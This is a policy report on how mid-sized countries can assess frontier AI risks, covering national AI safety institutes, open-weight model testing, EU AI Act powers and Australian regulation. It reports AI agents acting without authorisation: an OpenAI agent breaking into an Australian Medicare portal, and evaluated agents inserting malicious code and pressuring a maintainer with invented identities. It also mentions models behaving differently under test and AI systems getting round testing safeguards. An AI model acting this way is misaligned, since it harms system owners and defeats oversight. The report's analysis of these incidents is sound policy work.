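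Both groups clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve, although the four results are related, so they should not count as four separate failures. The results also concern test scores, and someone can underestimate a model's mathematical ability while overestimating the harm it will do. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their worry about long-term disasters. A government therefore can't use this record to decide whether the worried experts or the relaxed ones are right.

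A second study by the institute, published in 2025, is closer to national risk assessment. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, a model OpenAI had released in April 2025 already matched the virologists.

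A model reached that level within months of the forecasts, so most of the specialists were wrong by at least five years about their own field. Their conditional estimate of 1.5% was still usable because it did not depend on when AI would reach that level.

It is unclear how much technical access improves judgement of AI risks. No published study seems to have asked people with and without access to estimate the same risks and then compared their estimates with what happened. Claims that insiders judge better, or that their closeness to the companies misleads them, are therefore plausible guesses.

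ENISA could now compare its testers' predictions with those of national officials who have read only the public documents. Both groups could give sealed estimates of what Mythos 5 will do on a list of new tasks and what damage similar models will cause within a year. The predictions about tasks would be easier to score than those about damage.

### What access does not settle

Even testers with complete access to a model learn only what it can do, and many things can prevent an ability from causing harm. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet.

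Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that it was 1.4 times as successful as the other group on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced success or more than doubled it.

In a laboratory trial, AI models that matched expert virologists on a written test gave novices at most modest help. The Dutch trend scan of 2024, which drew on public literature, had stated that the need for laboratories, money and materials remained an obstacle to using dangerous pathogens. On this point, general knowledge was a better guide to harm than a test score would have been. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models may help more. Its results are also weak evidence about cyberattacks, which require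 no laboratory.

Testers can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in ten million runs. A tester who watches 10,000 ordinary runs has a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen, but a developer that carries out a billion runs should expect about 100 break-ins. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations likely to trigger a break-in, but those tests don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a possibility the British institute is studying.

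Even with good access, the British testers did not foresee what would happen in their own experiments. In July 2026, agents they were evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them.

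Insiders can also have conflicts of interest. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too strongly may lose its cooperation, while the company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found. Individuals can have financial conflicts too. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Other governments should ask whether the testers they rely on have also sold any stakes in AI companies.

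### Arguments for and against relying on non-technical stakeholders

The case against giving a large role to people without technical knowledge is strongest for questions about what a model can do. A panel of nurses, mayors and union officials can't judge whether Mythos can break into a hospital's computer systems, and averaging their guesses won't help. Their guesses may do harm if a minister treats them as evidence. Organisers can also influence such panels easily, because participants tend to accept a briefing they can't check.

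But leaving out people without access to the models makes the assessment worse in other ways. A tester in London doesn't know that a Dutch hospital has no paper forms left or that a Medicare portal runs on old software, but someone who works there may well. People with different jobs also tend to make different mistakes, so they can catch errors that AI specialists share.

Legitimacy is a separate reason to include people without access to the models in assessing risks. Knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept. The British institute keeps much of its research private, and companies decide which governments may test their models. Yoshua Bengio told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, decide how to handle AI risks. If a government also leaves out its own citizens, the people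 who could lose their medical records or their jobs have no say at any stage.

The two kinds of knowledge can support each other. In the hospital example from the first section, backups for ten more hospitals would save 100 hospital-days of care in an attack. Suppose managers and patients agree that the yearly cost of the backups is as bad as losing five hospital-days. The backups are worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is above 5%. The technical experts, whose estimates ran from 1% to 30%, then need to agree only on whether the chance is above 5%.

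## Getting technical evidence from partners, public models and new institutes

Before a government pays for hospital backups, it needs at least a rough idea of what current AI models can do to hospital software. A government with no frontier developer at home can get evidence of this by founding an institute that tests models, using the work of other countries' institutes, testing open-weight models in place of closed ones, or legally requiring developers to hand over information.

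| Route | Cost | Speed | Independence | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own institute | From about A$7 million a year in Australia to £66 million in Britain | Months or years to set up | The government picks the questions, but developers decide on access | Whatever the developers allow it to examine |
| Partners' work | A few staff | Days, if the partner publishes | Low | Test methods, and the results a partner is free to share |
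| Open-weight models | A few hundred dollars of computing per test, plus skilled staff | Four to seven months behind closed models on cyberattacks | High, since nobody can take the model back | What a model can do without safeguards |
| Legal power | Lawyers and technical staff | Still unproven | High towards developers, but EU members rely on the Commission | Potentially internal documents and the model itself |

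Using one route can make another harder. A developer may refuse to show a model to an institute that could pass what it learns to a regulator.

### The British institute as a yardstick

Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Japanese Cabinet Office plan for strengthening Japan's own institute, puts the British institute's total staff at about 200 in September 2025, with a target of 300. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the British institute's budget as £66 million a year and notes that it can pay better than the rest of the civil service. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint.

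None of this funding comes with a right to see a model. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, but as Wählisch points out, it can't force a company to submit a model, strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Its access depends on the developers' goodwill and, since the White House interrupted it in September 2026, on the US government's as well.

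A large budget is not the only way to get early access to models. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, attributes the British institute's early access to its funding, which is 16 times that of Australia's institute. But the American agency has a fraction of the British budget and, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test models before release. Developers have an obvious reason to cooperate with the government that controls their exports.

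Funding probably matters more once an institute has a model to work with. Japan's institute signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Six months later, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the institute still lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations.

### Germany's decision and the questions it left open

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI safety and security institute. More than two years earlier, in Seoul, Germany had endorsed an international statement in favour of such institutes. To start quickly, the government built the institute around two existing authorities, the cybersecurity office BSI and the Federal Network Agency. This core was working by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its first location.

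The two authorities divide the work by type of danger, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The BSI handles attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency handles unintended errors, such as a medical AI system missing a tumour. An agent that breaks into a real server while doing harmless research, as OpenAI's did in Australia, falls within both authorities' remits.

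Pralle and colleagues consider the scope of the mandate the most important open question. The Council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. The government has since promised a broader institute without saying exactly how broad, so it is unclear whether the staff will also study biological weapons or loss of control. It is also unclear which models they will test. A model trained on genomes could help someone design a pathogen, but it might fall outside a mandate limited to general-purpose AI.

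Pay is another difficulty, because German rules normally stop federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies. Pralle and colleagues suggest a state-owned limited company with an exemption from this rule. The federal innovation agency SPRIND already works this way and can also carry 30% of its yearly allocation into later years. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the long-term legal form. Budget proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, which is close to the British level. The site for the second phase is also undecided, and the state of Saarland has offered to help with the rent.

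The temporary arrangement may deter developers from cooperating voluntarily. The Federal Network Agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and it can ask the European Commission to use its powers against a developer. A company might therefore worry that something it voluntarily showed the testers will appear in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute give the two authorities only general findings that don't identify a developer. That will be hard while the two authorities are themselves acting as the institute.

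Germany has also not settled what happens if the testers find a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction and when the government would have to tell the public. He warns that without a fixed procedure, the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing.

### What five other institutes have to work with

| Institute | Staff | Money | Main output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
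| Australia | Four teams, total not stated | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Joint tests with other countries; research on AI agents and oversight |
| Canada | Not stated | C$50 million over five years, plus C$50 million announced in June 2026 | Research grants, 13 government projects and joint tests |
| Japan | 31 in April 2026, some shared with other bodies | ¥8.8 billion in one supplementary budget | Guides for companies, and joint tests |
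| Singapore | Not stated | Part of a S$50 million grant to its host centre | Joint tests in several languages |
| India | Not stated | Not stated | Tools and frameworks, still in development |

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a branch of the industry ministry and has no statutory powers. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a set of released ministerial papers, describes four teams. One tests models, and the others watch for new risks, advise agencies and keep in touch with regulators. The budget works out at A$7.45 million a year. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about 30 specialists, with nothing left for computers.

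The ministry announced Australia's AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and planned to have its own testing capability ready by the end of April 2026. In a July speech, the assistant minister responsible (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*) said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He named neither the models nor the partners and gave no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute had any access that a paying customer lacks. It does have memorandums with frontier developers, according to its *About us* page. It is also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on harms that arise when many AI agents interact, and with the national science agency CSIRO on how people can check the work of very capable systems.

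Canada has mostly paid for research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a small policy office that works through two other bodies. The National Research Council runs projects for the government on subjects such as deepfake detection and AI agents. The research organisation CIFAR awards grants, which totalled C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). One of the larger CIFAR projects deals with AI-generated material in the courts and another with models that treat dialects unfairly. Both are worthwhile, but a minister could not use either to find out whether a new model can attack a power company.

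That may change, as the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced in June that the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute would expand its ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports C$50 million for this and related work. In July the institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

Japan's Cabinet Office admits that its own institute has too few people and too little money, has not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate political steering, and has mainly produced guides for companies. The institute has relied on national research bodies and contractors such as NEC for technical work. In December 2025 the prime minister asked for 200 staff, as many as Britain's has, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

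Funding has grown faster than staff numbers. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, two thirds of the British institute's yearly budget. However, the sum also covers research on robots, and the plan describes stable funding as an unsolved problem. A July overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still lists mostly guides, on subjects such as red-teaming, data quality and incident response.

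Less is known about the last two institutes, in Singapore and India. Singapore's is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore AISI's *About us* mentions a S$50 million grant, but it funds all the centre's work on trustworthy technology. The institute's areas of interest include testing, safer model design and ways to verify content, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About us*. India's institute connects universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies in what the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) calls a "hub-and-spoke" model. It is hard to find a headcount, a budget or a published test of a frontier model for India's institute.

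A country that founds an institute on the Australian or Canadian scale should therefore expect a team that can understand other people's tests and run some of its own, but that will not match the British institute.

### Sharing tests and methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates it. Germany and the Netherlands have no seats of their own, and India is not a member.

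The network's joint tests have covered how to test general-purpose models, how models behave in different languages, and the risks of AI agents, including data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Members divide the languages among themselves. In the tests that Singapore and Britain led, Canada supplied Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. No institute could easily test in so many languages alone, and a test only in English would miss failures such as the leak of protected data after one question in Khmer.

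These exercises mainly serve to improve the measurements, which is the purpose Australia's institute gives for them. That purpose is sensible because two institutes that run the "same" test with different time limits or translations can reach opposite conclusions. Members learn how to test a model, but they learn much less about what the next unreleased model will do.

In a more targeted collaboration, two members, the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how far the model got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2, a rival Chinese model, but much worse than the best American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards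 did not stop it from helping with attacks. Any government, including those outside the network, can use the result as soon as it is published.

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, also promised that Britain would publish best practice for evaluations in July, and named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that, according to Charlton, give it access to shared testing methods, expertise and information about risks.

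Methods are easier to share than results, which may contain a developer's confidential information if the model is unreleased. A British tester can give an Australian colleague the software for a test without asking anyone, but the colleague still needs the developer's permission to run it on an unreleased model. Pralle and colleagues think that until Germany's own institute is fully built, the country's ability to anticipate risks depends heavily on what partners are willing to share. The same is true of any country that relies mainly on partners for technical evidence.

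When members of the network use the same methods, they also repeat any mistakes in them. To catch these mistakes, one member could occasionally build its own version of a test from the written description alone, and the network could compare the two sets of results.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for closed ones

A government that can't examine a closed model can examine an open-weight model with similar abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how good a substitute this is. The institute used two kinds of test to compare two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models from American companies.

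The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to eight that usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and each model tried it ten times.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
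|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, five months older |
| Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | Behind Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The institute concludes that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The last cell of the table doesn't quite fit this range, because V4-Pro did worse on the network test than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyberattacks. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

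The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. They also lack the alarms and human defenders of a well-protected company. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so those models may be slightly closer to the frontier than they appear in the figures.

The cost of running the models is encouraging for a small country. A full run on the simulated network used up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, that cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 would cost $460. The short tasks allow at most 875 million tokens (70 × 5 × 2.5 million), which would cost roughly $400 with GLM-5.2. Nearly all the expense is in hiring people who can build a realistic network and interpret what the model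 does in it.

Open models also allow tests that a closed model's developer might forbid. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro showed little resistance to harmful requests, and when V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again. A ministry can run such a model on its own machines, so its questions about weak points in Dutch hospitals never leave the country.

Testing the stand-in provides no evidence about the closed model's safeguards, which determine what an ordinary criminal can get out of the closed model. It also can't show how a particular developer's agents behave when a website refuses them access, because that depends on how the developer trained them.

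The institute warns that readers can't draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The AI Security Institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar overall gap of four to eight months, based on external data, but an average can hide large differences. A company that trains its model mostly on programming might be four months behind in cyberattacks and 18 months behind in biology. Officials who want to know about biological weapons would have to measure the gap in biology separately.

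### How much warning time this gives

The institute calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time". When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders have some months before a similar ability is likely to appear in a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match them between August and November 2026. With last year's lag of six to ten months, that would happen between October 2026 and February 2027. The institute cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match these particular jumps. Kimi K3 is far behind the best American models, which suggests that open models may take longer.

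Part of the time passes before anyone acts. Suppose a health ministry reads about a new closed model within a week, needs six weeks to agree on the money, and then needs 22 weeks to install backups in ten hospitals, for a total of 29 weeks. If the lag is seven months, or about 30 weeks, the backups would be ready with a week to spare. If it is four months, or about 17 weeks, the hospitals would be exposed for 12 weeks. Agreeing on the money in advance would cut that exposure to six weeks.

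Because open models lag behind closed ones, testing them gives officials no advance warning about closed models. An official who tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026 learned roughly what closed models could do between November and February. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, closed models could by June handle tasks two to 3.4 times as long. An official who reports the open model's result as "the current state of AI" will therefore understate the danger.

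The calculation also starts from release dates, but developers use their models internally before release. The OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal came from an internal test.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has made the main attempt to replace developers' goodwill with legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk to the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

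On paper, these powers go well beyond anything the British institute has. It is harder to judge whether they work in practice, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, and outsiders may not hear about them unless a dispute becomes public. The EU's cybersecurity agency did obtain access to Mythos, but that didn't test the new powers because it began with an offer from Anthropic.

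A member state doesn't automatically see what the Commission obtains. The national authorities that supervise products under the Act can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for their tasks. If such an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the Commission's AI Office for that information. The office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must keep it confidential. The officials who write the Dutch national risk analysis don't supervise products and have no comparable right.

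The law's purpose is another limit. As Pralle and colleagues explain, the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union's market, not by the exposure of a single member state, while national security remains each country's responsibility. The Commission may therefore have no reason to ask a developer the questions that matter most to the Dutch government, such as how a model performs against software that only Dutch hospitals use.

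### What countries outside the EU can do instead

Australia, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore can't use these powers, but they have some substitutes.

The most common arrangement is a memorandum with a developer. Japan's agreement with Anthropic covers the exchange of information and best practice, joint work on evaluation tools, and discussion of where the technology is heading. Six months later, by Japan's account, the agreement had not led to independent evaluations. A memorandum would be more useful if it specified which models the country's AI institute gets, how long before release it gets them, and what it may publish.

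Sector regulators already have legal powers over companies that use AI. The Australian government relies on these regulators and wants to apply existing law on consumer protection, medical products, workplace safety and online safety. A medical regulator can ask the maker of a diagnostic tool for evidence that it works. The maker may know little about the foreign model inside the tool, but it can test its own product, and repeated requests from the regulator give it a reason to press the model's developer for answers.

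Governments that buy AI services can also use their contracts to require suppliers to hand over test results, announce model changes in advance and report incidents within two days. One small country has little bargaining power, but several could agree on the same clauses. They could also ask developers for copies of the documents prepared for the Commission. Sending these to the Canadian government, for example, would take little effort, although a developer could still refuse.

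### How a small team could combine the routes

Suppose a country can spare eight people. Two follow the work of partner institutes and take part in joint tests. Four build and run tests on open-weight models. One handles contracts, memorandums and legal requests, and one turns the results into advice for ministries.

The team's first project should be something that no partner will do for it, such as building a copy of a typical hospital network in its country, with the software and defences those hospitals use. The British test networks have no active defences, and the British tests of Mythos Preview left open whether it could break into well-defended systems. The team could run each leading open model against the copy, with the defences on and then off, to show hospitals which defences are worth paying for.

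The copy would also help the team ask better questions. If every open model fails at the step of stealing an administrator's password, the team can ask the British institute whether the newest closed model gets past that kind of step. A partner may be able to answer yes or no even if it can't share its full results. If the answer is yes, the hospitals should fix that weakness without waiting for an open model that can exploit it.

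The team would be largely unable to assess biological risks itself. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens takes specialists and strict security, and eight people can't provide both alongside their other work. The team would have to rely on its partners for these tests, and it couldn't use the cyber lag to estimate when open models will catch up in biology. It would also know little about the safeguards of closed models, since a developer can block the account of anyone who sends thousands of harmful requests without permission.

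The largest gap is information about what developers do with models they haven't released. Of the four routes, only legal power could force a developer to disclose this, and only if someone knew what to ask. An eight-person team of this kind in Canberra would probably have heard about the Medicare break-in no earlier than anyone else, unless a member had been reading the portal's logs.

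## Turning the ranking into decisions

Once officials have scored the risks and gathered what technical evidence they can, they have to decide which measures to fund. They also need to estimate how much harm each measure would avert, because giving the largest risk the most money wastes money when the country can do little about it.

### Ranking by avertable harm

Suppose a ministry has $5 million to spend on one of two risks. The figures are invented, and harm means the expected loss over five years.

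| Risk | Expected harm | Reduction that $5 million buys | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign AI system escapes human control | $100 million | 2% | $2 million |
| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | $40 million | 30% | $12 million |

The ministry should spend the $5 million on protecting the hospitals. The other risk is two and a half times as large, but the money would do six times as much good protecting the hospitals. Spending it on the larger risk would save less than $5 million.

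A second $5 million for hospitals would achieve less, because the ministry would already have fixed the worst weaknesses. If it reduced the remaining $28 million in losses by 10%, it would avert only $2.8 million, and the ministry would do better to spend the money on something else, such as flood defences.

The table makes the order of the two risks look more certain than it is. Loss of control would rank above the other risk if its expected harm were more than $600 million, since 2% of $600 million is $12 million, the figure for the other risk. That is only six times the estimate, and nobody can estimate the harm from loss of control to within a factor of ten. Officials should publish the break-even figure with the ranking, so that someone who believes the harm is 20 times larger can see why their ranking differs.

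The reduction percentages are also judgements, and some are much better founded than others. A hospital can run a drill to find out how many days a backup saves, but a ministry is mostly guessing if it claims that its spending would make a Californian company's model 2% less likely to escape control.

### Risks that countries can reduce only together

Ranking by avertable harm can steer governments away from the worst dangers. If every country finds that it can cut a catastrophic risk by only 2%, every country will spend its money elsewhere, even if together they could have cut the risk by a lot.

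Countries should score joint action as a separate option. Suppose an international agreement would cut the first risk by 40%, which is worth $40 million to each country. A country that spends $1 million on diplomacy and technical staff raises the chance of an agreement by one percentage point. If it acts alone, its expected gain is 0.01 × $40 million = $0.4 million, less than it spent. If ten countries do the same, the chance rises by ten points and each country has an expected gain of $4 million for its $1 million, a better return than the hospitals offer.

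Such cooperation is also fragile, because a country that lets the other nine pay still gains $3.6 million. Each country therefore needs an assurance that it will have to pay only if enough others do. With these figures, if three countries pay, each of them comes out ahead.

In real negotiations, countries' contributions don't simply add up. Ten small countries may achieve almost nothing until the United States or China joins, and after that an eleventh small country may make little difference. Officials can account for this by scoring the option twice, with and without the two leading AI powers.

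### Four kinds of response

A government can try to influence developers abroad, limit its exposure, detect incidents or prepare to respond. Most risks call for some of each.

| Risk | Influence developers | Limit exposure | Detect incidents | Prepare to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on hospitals | Press for stronger safeguards against misuse | Replace or disconnect old systems | Monitor logs and share reports between hospitals | Test backups and practise working on paper |
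| Sudden loss of a foreign model | Put notice periods into contracts | Use several suppliers | Require early warning from suppliers | Keep an open-weight model ready to take over |
| An AI agent that breaks into government systems | Require companies to report such incidents | Take outdated portals offline | Search logs for automated intrusions | Name a contact who can isolate a system at any hour |
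| An AI-assisted biological attack | Require independent tests before release | Screen orders for made-to-order DNA | Monitor disease outbreaks | Stockpile medicines and train hospital staff |

The measures in the first column depend on foreign companies and governments, but a country can take most of the others itself. Domestic measures are the better investment against the loss of a foreign model, since no contract overrides an American export order. Influence over developers matters much more for a biological attack, because hospitals can only treat people who are already ill.

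Australia has recently funded several of these domestic measures. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that, after the Medicare incident, the Department of Home Affairs ordered a government-wide stocktake of systems, to be completed by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. The next stage of the national cybersecurity strategy includes more exercises that test how organisations coordinate in a crisis. Home affairs minister Tony Burke's announcement, *SECURING OUR FUTURE*, puts the additional funding for the whole stage at A$89.3 million over four years, about three times the AI Safety Institute's budget for a similar period.

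Preparedness is useful even when the forecast about AI is wrong, as with the hospital backups in the first section. It also strengthens the government's bargaining position. A foreign supplier can't easily threaten to withdraw a service that the country can do without, so the government can insist on its privacy rules or turn down a bad contract. A well-prepared country can also adopt useful AI sooner, because a failure would do less damage.

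But preparedness has limits. Backups have to be maintained every year, and no hospital drill would help against an AI system that seized control of much of the world's infrastructure. Preparedness can also shift the burden from the companies that create a risk to the people who suffer from it. Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian survey of AI threats, made this objection in Australians for AI Safety's press release. He compared making businesses responsible for flaws inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

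### How Australian policy changed

Australia spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would have set basic duties on fairness, accountability and transparency. The consultation found existing laws inadequate. But the proposal disappeared after its main backer, the industry minister Ed Husic, lost his post in May 2025, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*.

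In August 2025 the Productivity Commission also recommended against mandatory guardrails. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the Commission preferred existing laws that apply to any technology and feared that new ones would discourage innovation.

Good Ancestors presented its survey as the gap analysis the Commission wanted and used it to argue for new rules. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, instead dropped the guardrails and relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed an approach that starts from gaps in the law, while Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared it to regulating drones with road rules. The plan provided for the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2026 the government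 scrapped a separate body of expert advisers that it had spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up.

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction and promised to legislate Australian AI Standards. When announced, the standards had little to do with frontier models. His announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, deals mostly with the power and water that data centres use and with artists' control over their work. It mentions safety requirements but doesn't specify what developers would have to do.

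The specific duties came after OpenAI disclosed the Medicare incident in September. On 8 October, assistant minister Andrew Charlton outlined a law that would judge companies by how well they manage risks rather than against a fixed list of threats, according to a Russian technology site's summary, *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). He argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies compete, while detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. Workplace safety and bank supervision already work similarly.

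On 10 November, the government announced the main duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
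- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials have also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

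CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The government hasn't yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or "rapidly". How much the law achieves will depend on these definitions, and a reporting deadline will do little unless companies also have a duty to look for incidents.

A parliamentary committee has since proposed much deeper access to AI companies. Its final report makes 46 recommendations and envisages evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the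 basis of certain information it had to report, though regulators could still investigate independently.

Employee-like access would let Australia see what developers do with unreleased models. But the recommendations don't change the law, and a company could respond to strict duties by leaving a market of 28 million people. Australia would then face less risk from using the company's models in its own services, but more from losing access to them. Criminals abroad could still use the same models against Australian targets.

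### How much credit the assessment deserves

Within 15 months of the Australian survey, the government had created the AI Safety Institute and announced binding rules for frontier developers, much as the survey's organisers had recommended. The order of events is only weak evidence that the assessment led to these decisions.

Experts had been calling for an institute since 2023, and hundreds of people had signed a letter in March 2025, five months before the survey results came out. The Business Council of Australia also supported the idea. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler himself credited the people who "signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs". The survey was part of that campaign, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the rest of the campaign.

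The incident explains more of the later change, though not all of it. Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the Medicare breach, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. All six duties also match recommendations that the parliamentary committee sent him on 12 October. But Albanese had promised the AI Standards two months before OpenAI told the government what had happened. Charlton had also named misaligned AI systems as a separate kind of risk in early July, according to the law firm Maddocks.

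For unauthorised agent actions, the survey's list of threats was more useful than its ranking. Its example of such an action, a break-in during market research, closely resembles the Medicare incident ten months later. But this category was not the experts' top priority, so a government that had followed their ranking would have started with a different threat.

Governments could make such questions easier to answer by recording which assessment they used for each decision and what they would have done without it. Australia hasn't even published the full review of the Medicare incident, apparently for national security reasons.

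### The joint statement of September 2026

Countries without a frontier developer have also begun to act jointly. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb launched a statement on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

Its 22 signatories are leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counts 22 countries.

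| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, European Commission |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign at the launch. Other leaders can still add their names.

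The signatories say that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They refer to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems, and make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
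3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

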